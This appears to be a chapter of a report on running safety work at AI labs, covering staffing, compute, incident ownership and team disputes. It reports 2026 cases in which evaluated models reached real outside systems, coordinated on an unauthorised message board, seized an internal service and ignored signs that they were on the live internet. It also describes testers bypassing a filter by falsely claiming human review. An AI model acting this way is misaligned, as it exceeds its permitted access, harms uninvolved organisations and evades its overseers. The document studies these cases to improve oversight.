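| Reassignment | Work close to what people already do | Teach the risks and set priorities | Other teams lose staff, who may soon return |
| Contractors | Short tasks that need a rare skill | Define, supervise and check the work | Knowledge leaves with them |
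| Automated evaluation | Large numbers of repeatable tests | Design the tests and judge doubtful results | Warnings pile up for the same few people |

### Anthropic's reassignments in 2026

Anthropic moved large numbers of staff twice in 2026. In early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, because Claude Mythos had become attractive to well-resourced attackers and employees were using far more autonomous agents. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated researchers from model training to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, and the company disclosed the effort on 31 August.

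The 150 engineers were between 3% and 7% of the company, depending on how many of its 2026 recruits had arrived by April. They probably needed little retraining for much of the work, which included retiring old infrastructure, blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, and cutting the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. A good product engineer has done similar things before, but would have been far less useful for judging whether a model's advice could help someone make a pathogen.

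Anthropic also set strict exit criteria for each team, which defined when the work was finished and gave managers a reason not to take people back early. This is the most useful part of the example for other labs. The evidence that it worked is Anthropic's own statement that most teams met the criteria, but the statement doesn't describe them.

The effort also had a serious gap. Anthropic acknowledges that the work on containing and monitoring agents overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The incidents it reported in July happened in that area. Extra staff help with the tasks on the list, so before moving people, a lab should ask someone outside the effort what the list leaves out.

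The second round of moves came in the autumn. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model) and inference (running finished models). At that time, it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Scripps News reports that the company is using an extra six weeks before its next training run partly to make these moves.

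Six weeks is a short time to retrain anyone. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, a newcomer would still be producing a quarter of normal output when the delay ended. People who already know the company should learn faster, especially if their new work is close to their old jobs. A reinforcement-learning researcher knows how models exploit badly set rewards, so she could start repairing training environments within days. An inference engineer could soon help build a monitor that runs while the model answers. Neither would be ready to run a biology evaluation by January. The moves may therefore help more with safeguards than with judging what a new model can do.

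A lab can make such moves more productive by giving each person a specific project and a colleague who already knows the risk. The new team should also agree on some basic terms:

- who owns the project, and which decisions that person can make
- what has to be true before anyone goes back
- who reviews the person's performance during the assignment
- who looks after the work afterwards

The performance review matters for the same reason it does for embedded specialists. The last item matters because some safety work never ends. A team can finish blocking outbound traffic, but someone has to watch the monitors every day after the borrowed engineers leave.

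Moving senior leaders is harder to organise. Suppose someone who ran a large training team joins a monitoring project led by a specialist ten years her junior. She has more influence with executives and probably more experience of managing people, but the specialist knows what the monitor is likely to miss. The lab could put the newcomer in charge of staffing and schedules and let the specialist decide whether the monitor is good enough. If the lab doesn't make this division clear, colleagues may defer to the newcomer because of her standing, even on technical questions she is still learning about.

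This need for coordination will remain after the current moves. Many goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public plan for safety work, require large efforts across many departments. Each of these goals still needs one owner, because without one, involving more departments will mostly add meetings.

### How Britain and the United States built testing institutes

Governments have had to build similar teams, and Britain's grew quickly from almost nothing. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so he could take problems with hiring or money straight to people who could fix them.

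Hogarth wrote in the taskforce's first progress report, published that September, that the department had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. He recruited people whose names would help attract others. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director, Jade Leung came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving later joined from Google DeepMind. An advisory board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and senior national security officials.

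In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. Its mandate was to test advanced models, do basic safety research and share information, not to regulate companies. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

| Date | Technical staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher in the department | £100 million initial commitment |
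| May 2024 | More than 30 | Initial commitment continues |
| 2025 | More than 100 | About £66 million a year |

The institute published its first detailed results on a group of models in May 2024, about 11 months after Hogarth's appointment. It had tested five large language models, which it did not name. Some could answer chemistry and biology questions at about the level of people with doctorates. Several could solve simple hacking challenges meant for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. All five remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The institute also made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, available to others.

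In November 2023 the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency of the Commerce Department. The institute also hired well-known experts, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, but it started with about $10 million and had no chair who reported to the president. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute's first director left in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

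The British institute had more money, and its chair had better access to the head of government. It also grew large enough to test more kinds of risk. This fits the idea that a new team needs a powerful sponsor, but the two countries' politics differ, so comparing them can't show how much the sponsor mattered. Staff numbers also don't measure output, and neither government published how much work each tester completed.

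According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, testers from both institutes materially improved the security of Anthropic's systems, and such partnerships work best when the technical teams work closely together. In one case, the testers found that they could get a request past an early Anthropic filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. An outside team may think of such a trick because it didn't build the filter.

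A lab can copy Hogarth's access to senior decision-makers, his early recruitment of respected experts and his clear mandate, but it can't easily copy his starting position. The taskforce had almost no existing work for new staff to interrupt, so Brooks's law applied less strongly than it would to a team with a launch next week. Many of its first experts already knew the field, but a lab that needs another hundred evaluators will have to train most of them. The institute also doesn't sell a frontier model, so its example offers little help to a safety leader who wants to take staff from a team that brings in revenue or has to ask for a delay that would cost the company money.

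### Computing power as part of team size

An evaluator who waits two weeks for computing power adds little to the team during that time. If 20 evaluators share 400 chips, each has 20 on average. If the lab hires 40 more evaluators without buying more chips, the average falls below seven, and the new staff may mostly lengthen the queue.

Safety teams compete for this computing power with almost everyone else. At OpenAI, Mark Chen helps decide which research ideas get it. The Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) describes him ranking about 300 projects in a 500-person research lab. According to people close to the company quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), researchers outside the main language-model work often had requests refused or got too little computing power to test their ideas. Chen rejected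 their account of the company's priorities. The article doesn't show how safety requests fared.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, soon after the team's leaders left, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Its unnamed sources said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power. These accounts support the claim of a shortage fairly well, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show its size. The company dissolved the team after less than a year, so nobody can know whether it would have kept the pledge by 2027.

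The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's share of the total would shrink as the company added more. If the total tripled, the team's share would fall below 7%.

In September 2026 Chen estimated that 5 to 10% of OpenAI's computing power had moved to safety. This could be more computing power than the earlier 20%, because the total had grown in between. If the total had grown tenfold, 5% of it would be two and a half times as much as 20% of the old total. Chen's figure covers only the computing power that was moved, so the full amount for safety should be higher if safety teams already had some. Chen is a company executive, and no outside body has confirmed the estimate.

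Heath (2026) reported for TIME, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that in August OpenAI had paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. A pause can free chips for safety staff to use without taking them from anyone else. How many of those chips the safety staff keep when a large training run needs them again would be a better sign of the company's priorities.

Some of the computing power that a lab counts as safety spending isn't available to the safety team's researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company's new monitoring has this effect. If that overhead applied to every job, monitoring would use about a sixth of the total computing power. The monitoring may be worthwhile, but a lab could truthfully report that a large share of its computing power goes to safety while its evaluators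 still waited for chips.

A head of safety should therefore ask for computing power and staff in the same budget request. If the lab approves 40 recruits but only enough chips to keep 10 of them busy, she should hire 10 and explain that the other tests will be late because the lab refused the rest of the chips.

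## Making someone answerable for test environments and incidents

A lab with more staff and chips can run more tests, and the tests themselves can do harm. In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing for hacking ability got into the computer systems of real organisations that had never agreed to take part. A lab therefore has to decide who is answerable for its tests, even if it has already decided who approves releases.

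### Six duties in every test

In a cyber evaluation, one group may write the tasks, another may run the computers, a contractor may host the exercise, and someone else may read the logs. The task writers may assume that the machines have no internet connection, while the people who run the machines may leave one open because some tests need it. Whoever reads the logs sees a model attacking a computer, which is expected in such a test. Each group can do its part reasonably well without anyone checking that the target is simulated.

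The table assigns the duties in the imaginary lab from earlier sections.

| Duty | Owner in the lab | What a contractor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the set-up | Evaluation lead for that risk | A written description of the targets, permitted actions and network access |
| Confirm isolation | A security engineer who did not build the test | A dated check of the actual machines before each run |
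| Watch the run | Safety officer on call | Live logs, and a contact who answers at night |
| Stop the run | Whoever is watching | A way for either company to shut down the machines |
| Tell those affected | Incident lead | Details of every outside system the model reached |
| Tell the authorities | General counsel | Preserved logs and the date of discovery |

Every owner works for the lab, even when a contractor does most of the work, because the lab supplies the model and often switches off its usual safeguards for the test. The contract should therefore let the security engineer inspect the contractor's machines and shut them down.

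Whoever approves the set-up should also check that the tasks can be solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind that incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable, because a model that can't finish a task legitimately is more likely to stray outside the exercise.

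The person watching a run can stop it alone, but only the head of safety can approve a restart. The chief executive still decides what to tell the public, but she should authorise the incident lead in advance to warn victims privately, because an organisation whose passwords have leaked shouldn't have to wait for a press release.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an unauthorised message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cyber evaluation in which agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report.

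A second alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and repaired it, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

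| Date | What people at OpenAI knew or did | Days before the attack began on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board | About 46 |
| 27 June | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Responders found a serious compromise of an internal service | 6 |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | 4 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. The failure to act seems more important here, because staff had noticed enough to justify a closer look. OpenAI has not identified anyone whose job was to put these observations together. It also hasn't made clear whether the team in May told anyone outside its group, so diffusion of responsibility is a plausible but unproven explanation.

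OpenAI learned of its role in the Hugging Face intrusion partly because Hugging Face had already disclosed it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and established the connection to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

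OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the run should have stopped, because the responders had found that the activity was real. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it and which teams must respond. But the published plan assigns the response to teams and doesn't name the people who will make these decisions.

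The outside investigation can't fill that gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, but the paper gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the observation in May and the response after 13 July, and the investigators mainly studied the agents. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's staff therefore comes from OpenAI.

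### Four labs and one contractor

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own old cyber evaluations. It began on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On Monday 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it had used, and it told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

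The same contractor, Irregular, also worked for Anthropic's rivals. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July. If Anthropic's notice of 27 July alerted Irregular, the warning reached the other labs within days, and the public learned of it later.

| Lab | How it learned of the problem | Public disclosure | Public explanation |
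|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review | 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| OpenAI | Unclear, though Irregular said it told the developers | 4 August | A misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Unclear, though Irregular said it told the developers | 18 September | Irregular called it the same issue |

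In an explanation quoted in Hamit (2026), *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, Meta blames the contractor. The word "misunderstanding" implies that two companies share the fault. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, when they did. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that some realistic tests need controlled internet access, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each set-up with customers. The missing duty was probably the second in the table. Somebody at each lab should have tested the connection, or at least read and signed a description of it.

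Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can include thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to question the set-up, so a lab that wants a careful isolation check should allow time for it in the contract.

Monitoring the runs was also hard. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, of which six were involved in the incidents. Someone reading a random tenth of the runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>) of seeing at least one of the six, and someone reading a random hundredth would have had about a 6% chance. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward, so it could easily have missed all six. Irregular adds that the problems usually appeared hundreds of turns into a run, in logs full of attacks that were part of the test.

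In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked whether the company had collected network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth, in which an early version of one of its models had got into outside systems in January. The first review had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. A lab can avoid some of these problems by having one person keep a list of every test environment, including those that contractors run.

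The contractor, Irregular, declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It timed its own review to follow its customers' statements, so the labs chose the order in which the public learned what had happened. A lab with an unreleased model can reasonably demand confidentiality, but this shouldn't delay a warning to a victim. The contract can require the contractor to warn every affected client and outside organisation within a day, without naming the other labs.

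### The Medicare case

In another case, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to systems of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. In October the company admitted that its response was "not good enough".

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | Duty in question |
|---|---|---|---|
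| Access | 18 June | – | Confirming isolation |
| Discovery by OpenAI | August | 44 to 74 | Watching the run |
| Notice to the government | 10 September | 10 to 40 | Telling those affected and the authorities |
| OpenAI's admission | October | 21 to 51 | Reviewing the response |

The government waited 84 days. At least half of that time passed before OpenAI knew, and better monitoring might have shortened that part. The access came about three weeks after the internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. It isn't clear whether the same models were involved, but a wider search then might have led staff to look for this type of event.

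The wait after the discovery is harder to defend. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, but took at least ten days to tell Australia. Hugging Face was easier to notify because it had already announced the attack and OpenAI had been in touch with it as a customer. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's staff may have needed time to work out what the model had reached and which officials to call. So some of the delay could have been justified, but a first notice can be short and list what the lab doesn't know yet.

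The dates alone don't show who at OpenAI was supposed to send the notice. Either nobody had the duty, somebody had it without a deadline, or somebody missed the deadline, and each problem would need a different fix. Because Medicare is a government scheme, one call to the right office could at least have started both of the last two duties in the earlier table.

### Blame and repair

It would be easy to scapegoat the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June. If a lab dismissed people for a judgement like that, the next responder might stop every run at the first alert, which would be safe, but she might also avoid recording that she had looked. The lab would then lose the reports it needs most, because a log can show that an alert was closed but often not why it seemed harmless at the time.

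Many software companies use blameless reviews, which examine why a mistake made sense to the person who made it and don't punish honest errors. Anthropic cites this practice and is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good way to stop two companies arguing over their share of the fault, but the lab still has to make one person responsible for the repairs.

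A review that doesn't name who is responsible for repairs can leave the fault in place. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised Irregular's review because it had no dates, no named owners for repairs and no criteria by which outsiders could check them. Irregular had also given different explanations for why a fictional target shared its name with a real website: human oversight, the site's obscurity and the constant registration of new addresses. Woodward pointed out that rechecking names before each test directly addresses only the last of these.

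The Record contrasts this with Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported an incident in its own testing that summer. The institute named the models, counted the incidents, said when they were detected and committed to an independent review.

A lab can protect people who make honest mistakes and still name the people who have to repair the damage. The published review can leave out the engineer who misread an alert, while the internal record names the manager who must change the alert by Friday. The lab should reserve punishment for things like hiding evidence, ignoring an order to stop or repeatedly missing repair deadlines.

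### An incident record

Suppose the imaginary lab discovers that a model in a contractor's cyber test has reached a real shipping company. The lab's record might look like this, with each person's name next to the job title. The deadlines are suggestions, and the law may set shorter ones.

| Action | Owner | Deadline after discovery | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop this test and any others on the same system | Safety officer on call | 30 minutes | Shutdown logs from the lab and the contractor |
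| Warn the shipping company | Incident lead | 24 hours | A reply from its security staff, or a log of attempts through two channels |
| Have the contractor warn its other affected clients | Incident lead | 24 hours | The contractor's dated confirmation |
| Notify the authorities | General counsel | 3 days | Copies of the notices, or signed reasons for not sending one |
| Search earlier tests for the same fault | Evaluation lead for cyber | 10 days | A list of every environment searched and any left out |
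| Close the connection | Head of security | Before restart | Failed connection attempts from every machine, repeated by someone outside the team |
| Find out why the model kept going | Head of training | 30 days, with a first answer before restart | Results from new tests of the model's behaviour |
| Approve the restart | Head of safety | After the proofs needed for restart | Signed reasons |

Any overdue item should go to the chief executive the next morning. In the Medicare case, a rule like this would have alerted her to a late notice on the second day. Internal audit should check the proofs, because an owner under pressure may report a repair as finished when she has only ordered it.

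The record should start with the first sign of trouble, who saw it and whom they told. Staff should search old alerts for this before they write anything else, because the observation from May could have changed how OpenAI's responders understood what they found in July.

The record should also separate facts from explanations, because first explanations are often wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. After further study, it concluded that its models had acted recklessly and dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet. It also admitted that its earlier claims about what the models believed were too strong. The change in explanation affects who has to fix the problem, because a security engineer can close an open connection, but the people who train the model have to deal with its recklessness.

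An outside investigation can test the lab's explanation if the investigators have enough time and access. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine which safeguards were active and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. A lab should also ask the investigators to find out which employees saw the early signs and where their reports went.

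## Settling disputes between internal groups before they cause delay

A warning can reach the right people and still lead to no action because two groups in a lab disagree about who should respond or what counts as dangerous. Fast hiring makes such groups more likely to form, since new staff often arrive with people they already know.

### How recruits turn into factions

Suppose the imaginary lab needs ten more cyber evaluators within a few months. It hires a well-known researcher from a rival, and four of her colleagues follow. It also hires the head of a security company's testing team, who brings four of her own staff. The researchers from the rival lab have spent years measuring models against thresholds, and they worry most about what next year's model will do. The security testers have spent years cleaning up after real break-ins and care more about how criminals can use the current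 one. Recruits from universities may think neither group's tests have proper controls.

This can cause trouble even when nobody behaves badly. When a result is unclear, each evaluator asks someone whose judgement she trusts, usually an old boss or colleague. The two groups can then believe different things about the same model for weeks before anyone notices.

Researchers who study teams call the boundary between such groups a faultline. Lau and Murnighan introduced the idea in 1998, defining faultlines as "hypothetical dividing lines that may (or may not) split a group into subgroups" (quoted in Zhang and Chen, 2023, *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance through Subgroup Formation*). A faultline is strong when several differences divide people into the same subgroups. In the imaginary team, former employer, profession, start date and leader all separate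 the same five people from the other five. The faultline would be weaker if each leader managed some people from both employers, because leader and former employer would then divide the team differently. A faultline is dormant when the differences exist but members don't see themselves as separate groups, and it becomes active when they start to.

Some teams have a faultline from their first day because their members represent two organisations. In *Factional groups*, Li and Hambrick (2005) collected two waves of data on 71 management groups in joint ventures. The data strongly supported their proposal that large demographic differences between the two sides lead to arguments about the work, personal hostility and a breakdown of teamwork, and then to poor performance. Hambrick, Li and colleagues (2001) had argued earlier that moderate differences between the parent companies' managers can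 produce useful disagreement, while large ones can start a downward spiral. The divide is milder for a lab's recruits, because they no longer work for their old employers and often own shares in the new one.

### How much harm faultlines do

The best-known estimate of the harm is no longer usable. *Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011) combined 39 studies of 4,366 teams and concluded that teams with stronger faultlines had more conflict and performed worse. Bezrukova et al. (2015) cite its correlation of −0.14 between faultline strength and performance. But Thatcher and Patel later retracted the paper after finding errors that they thought might affect their conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*.

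Both of them also worked on *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), a much larger analysis that combined 168 studies of 24,953 teams. Teams with dormant faultlines had more conflict, but dormant faultlines had no direct relationship with performance overall. They did harm by becoming active. Once the researchers accounted for activation, teams with dormant faultlines were better at sharing and discussing information. The lack of an overall link to performance may not fully apply to a safety team, though, because dormant faultlines were associated with worse performance in teams below top management.

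Zhang and Chen analysed 96 studies, separating visible differences, such as age or profession, from hidden ones, such as values and commitment to a goal. The correlation between faultlines and the formation of subgroups was 0.134 for visible differences and 0.489 for hidden ones, although the second figure rests on only three results and could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.83. Faultlines had a small effect on performance through subgroups and poorer teamwork, at −0.015 for visible differences and −0.049 for hidden ones. The larger figure means that a team whose faultline was one standard deviation stronger would perform about a twentieth of a standard deviation worse in this way.

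Team age seems to matter too. In teams that had existed for less than a year, visible differences had a correlation of 0.254 with subgroup formation, compared with 0.083 in older teams. The correlation between hidden differences and performance was 0.076 in newer teams and −0.130 in older ones. Neither of these two correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero, but they differ significantly from each other.

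This suggests that a lab takes little risk simply by hiring security engineers and machine-learning researchers into one team. Zhang and Chen found that visible differences related to the work, such as education and professional background, improved teamwork. An unspoken disagreement about how dangerous the models are is more likely to cause trouble, and it may get worse as people learn what their colleagues think. The average effects are too small to show that factions usually cripple a team, but an average over thousands of ordinary teams may hide a few very damaging disputes.

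### From an unclear mandate to a decision by default

In the earlier cyber example, three bodies each thought they only advised, but disputes between groups more often start to cause delay when two groups both think the decision is theirs. One such case begins three weeks before a planned launch, when the head of research asks "the safety organisation" whether a new model has reached the cyber threshold.

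| Days | What happens | What the lab learns about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Both groups of recruits claim the question and start preparing tests | Nothing |
| 4–9 | Each runs its own evaluation, and 30 of the 40 tasks are the same in both | Something useful, much of it twice |
| 10–14 | One group reports 45% and the other 60%, and each leader takes her result to the executive who hired her | Nothing |
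| 15–20 | The two executives hold two meetings, and each ends with a request for a joint paper on methods | Very little |
| 21 | The launch date arrives, nobody has formally objected, and the product team releases the model | Nothing |

The lab spends six of the 21 days testing the model and most of the other 15 on the dispute. The difference in scores could have been informative, because the second group probably had better tools. But by day 10, the first group can't admit this without also conceding that the second group should have run the test. The executives make the dispute worse by defending people they recruited and may have promised authority to.

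Nobody decides to accept the risk. If the lab's rule were that a launch waits until someone answers, the same dispute would delay the launch instead of letting it go ahead unexamined, and people outside the company might mistake the delay for caution.

### Fast and slow decisions in eight computer companies

Research on the computer industry of the 1980s gives some idea of how to interrupt this sequence. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer companies with 50 to 500 employees. The research team interviewed every member of top management about one or two major decisions, asking mostly about facts and dates, and built a timeline of each decision. The four fast companies took six weeks to four months per decision, with an average of 2.4 months across five decisions. The four slow companies took six to 18 months, with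 an average of 12 months across five decisions.

Eisenhardt found that executives who decided quickly used more information than slower ones, particularly current figures on operations and competitors, and developed more alternatives. Earlier writers had expected them to consult fewer people and consider fewer options. Speed had a clear relationship with how the executives ended their disagreements, as these examples show, but not with how much they disagreed. The company names are pseudonyms.

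| Company | Question | Months | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triumph | What should the next product be? | 1.5 | The chief executive chose once he sensed that everyone had spoken |
| Forefront | Should we develop a new product? | 2 | The chief executive chose after a series of meetings, with some executives still opposed |
| Alpha | Should we make an IBM-compatible product? | 12 | The chief executive imposed a new idea of his own as the annual meeting approached |
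| Omicron | Do we need a new strategy? | 12 | The main opponent left the company |
| Presidential | Should we develop a new product? | 18 | Several opponents left, and only one option remained |

All four fast companies used what one executive called "consensus with qualification". The team tried to agree, and if it couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the executive whose area the issue most affected. Most executives accepted this because they cared more about being heard than having the final say. At Presidential, by contrast, an executive complained that consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power".

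The chief executives of the fast companies also had an experienced adviser they could consult about any part of the business. These advisers often had little left to gain from promotion. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on the existing team, so he hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. A lab could give a similar role to a senior scientist who has no team to protect.

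### Why one powerful leader may not help

Giving one person all the power does not necessarily prevent delay in a lab. Alpha had an autocratic chief executive and took a year to decide. He worked on the decision alone, had many other duties and got little help from a divided team. *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt and Bourgeois, 1988) found that this was typical, as the four companies with the most powerful chief executives also had the most politics, meaning tactics such as withholding information, lobbying in private and forming alliances behind the scenes.

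At a company they call First, the chairman wanted to change the company's name, and all the other executives were against it. The heads of finance and marketing opposed him most actively but never joined forces. Each went to his usual allies, and neither knew what the other thought. The executives had settled into coalitions based on things like age, adjoining offices and an old school friendship, and these stayed the same whatever the issue.

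Two other companies are more relevant to labs that hire groups of people from the same employer. Most of Cowboy's top team had worked together at another company, and they kept their old alliances when they moved. Many of Promise's executives also came from the same previous employer but formed no lasting coalitions. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois attribute the difference to how each chief executive used power. People who can influence a decision in an open meeting have less reason to rely on old allies. If this is right, a lab can hire five people from a rival without creating a faction, provided they don't need their old boss's protection to be heard.

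A head of safety can have the final say without being an autocrat if she hears the arguments with everyone present before she decides. Problems start when executives believe the real decision is made in private.

The evidence for all this is thin. Judging by the pseudonyms and staff numbers, six companies seem to appear in both studies, which would mean the studies cover only ten companies in total. There are 70 ways to pick four companies out of eight, so if a researcher looked at 50 unrelated traits, each shared by exactly four of the eight, one or two would be expected to separate the fast companies from the slow ones perfectly by luck. Eisenhardt also developed her propositions from these companies, so they can't serve as an independent test.

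Weak performance may also cause politics, as well as result from it. Neutron hired a new chief executive to take charge because it was already weak, and politics followed. Both studies link the better pattern to stronger companies, but they partly measure strength by chief executives' ratings of their own firms. The stakes also differ, because a lab that quickly makes the wrong release decision can hurt other people, while a computer company that quickly chose the wrong product mostly hurt itself.

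### What each extra approval costs

Even without politics, approvals take time. Suppose each person who has to sign off on a safety report has a 50% chance of doing so in any given week. One signature then takes two weeks on average. Four signatures take eight weeks if each person waits for the one before. If all four get the report on the same day, the average is about 3.5 weeks, because the lab waits only for the slowest.

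The harm from removing reviewers depends on what they would have caught. Suppose ten launches out of 100 contain a serious error, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching each error. If reviewers catch errors independently, one reviewer will miss six of the ten on average, while four together will miss 10 × 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.3.

But reviewers with the same training may share a blind spot. The last column below assumes that they all miss the same half of the errors, and that each has an 80% chance of catching any given error in the other half. Each reviewer still catches the same share of errors on average as before.

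| Arrangement | Average wait | Chance of finishing within 4 weeks | Errors missed out of 10, independent reviewers | Errors missed out of 10, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign-off | 2 weeks | 94% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Two in parallel | 2.7 weeks | 88% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Four in parallel | 3.5 weeks | 77% | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Four in sequence | 8 weeks | 6% | 1.3 | 5.0 |

If four reviewers work in parallel instead of in sequence, the lab saves four and a half weeks and misses no more errors. Some effort is wasted, because the other three may review a report that the first would have sent back. Cutting the four parallel reviewers to one saves only another week and a half, and if the reviewers are independent, the lab misses almost five more serious errors in every 100 launches.

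If the reviewers share a blind spot, the third and fourth add almost nothing, and the lab would do better with two reviewers from different backgrounds. The imaginary lab can already draw these from its two groups of recruits. Letting one group take over all the testing would end their dispute but lose much of the value of having both. The lab can keep both groups as reviewers and give only one person the right to decide.

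### Three disputes at leading labs

Three well-known episodes are often described as conflicts between factions. Each counts as factional delay only if the conflict held up a decision that the company already had enough evidence to make.

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left around the same time, and in 2021 the group founded Anthropic. They had worked closely and left together, which fits the idea of a faction. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people with their own vision should pursue it with colleagues they trust.

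A delay is harder to find at OpenAI, which gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, while both sides still worked there. The public accounts don't establish that the disagreement held up any particular safety decision. The main harm to OpenAI was losing experienced people. The dispute ended much like those at Omicron and Presidential, with one side leaving, but this time the people who left started a competitor. The split may have made decisions easier inside both companies while adding to the pressure on each to release models quickly.

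The crisis of November 2023 is the most disputed of the three. On 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had agreed to return under a mostly new board.

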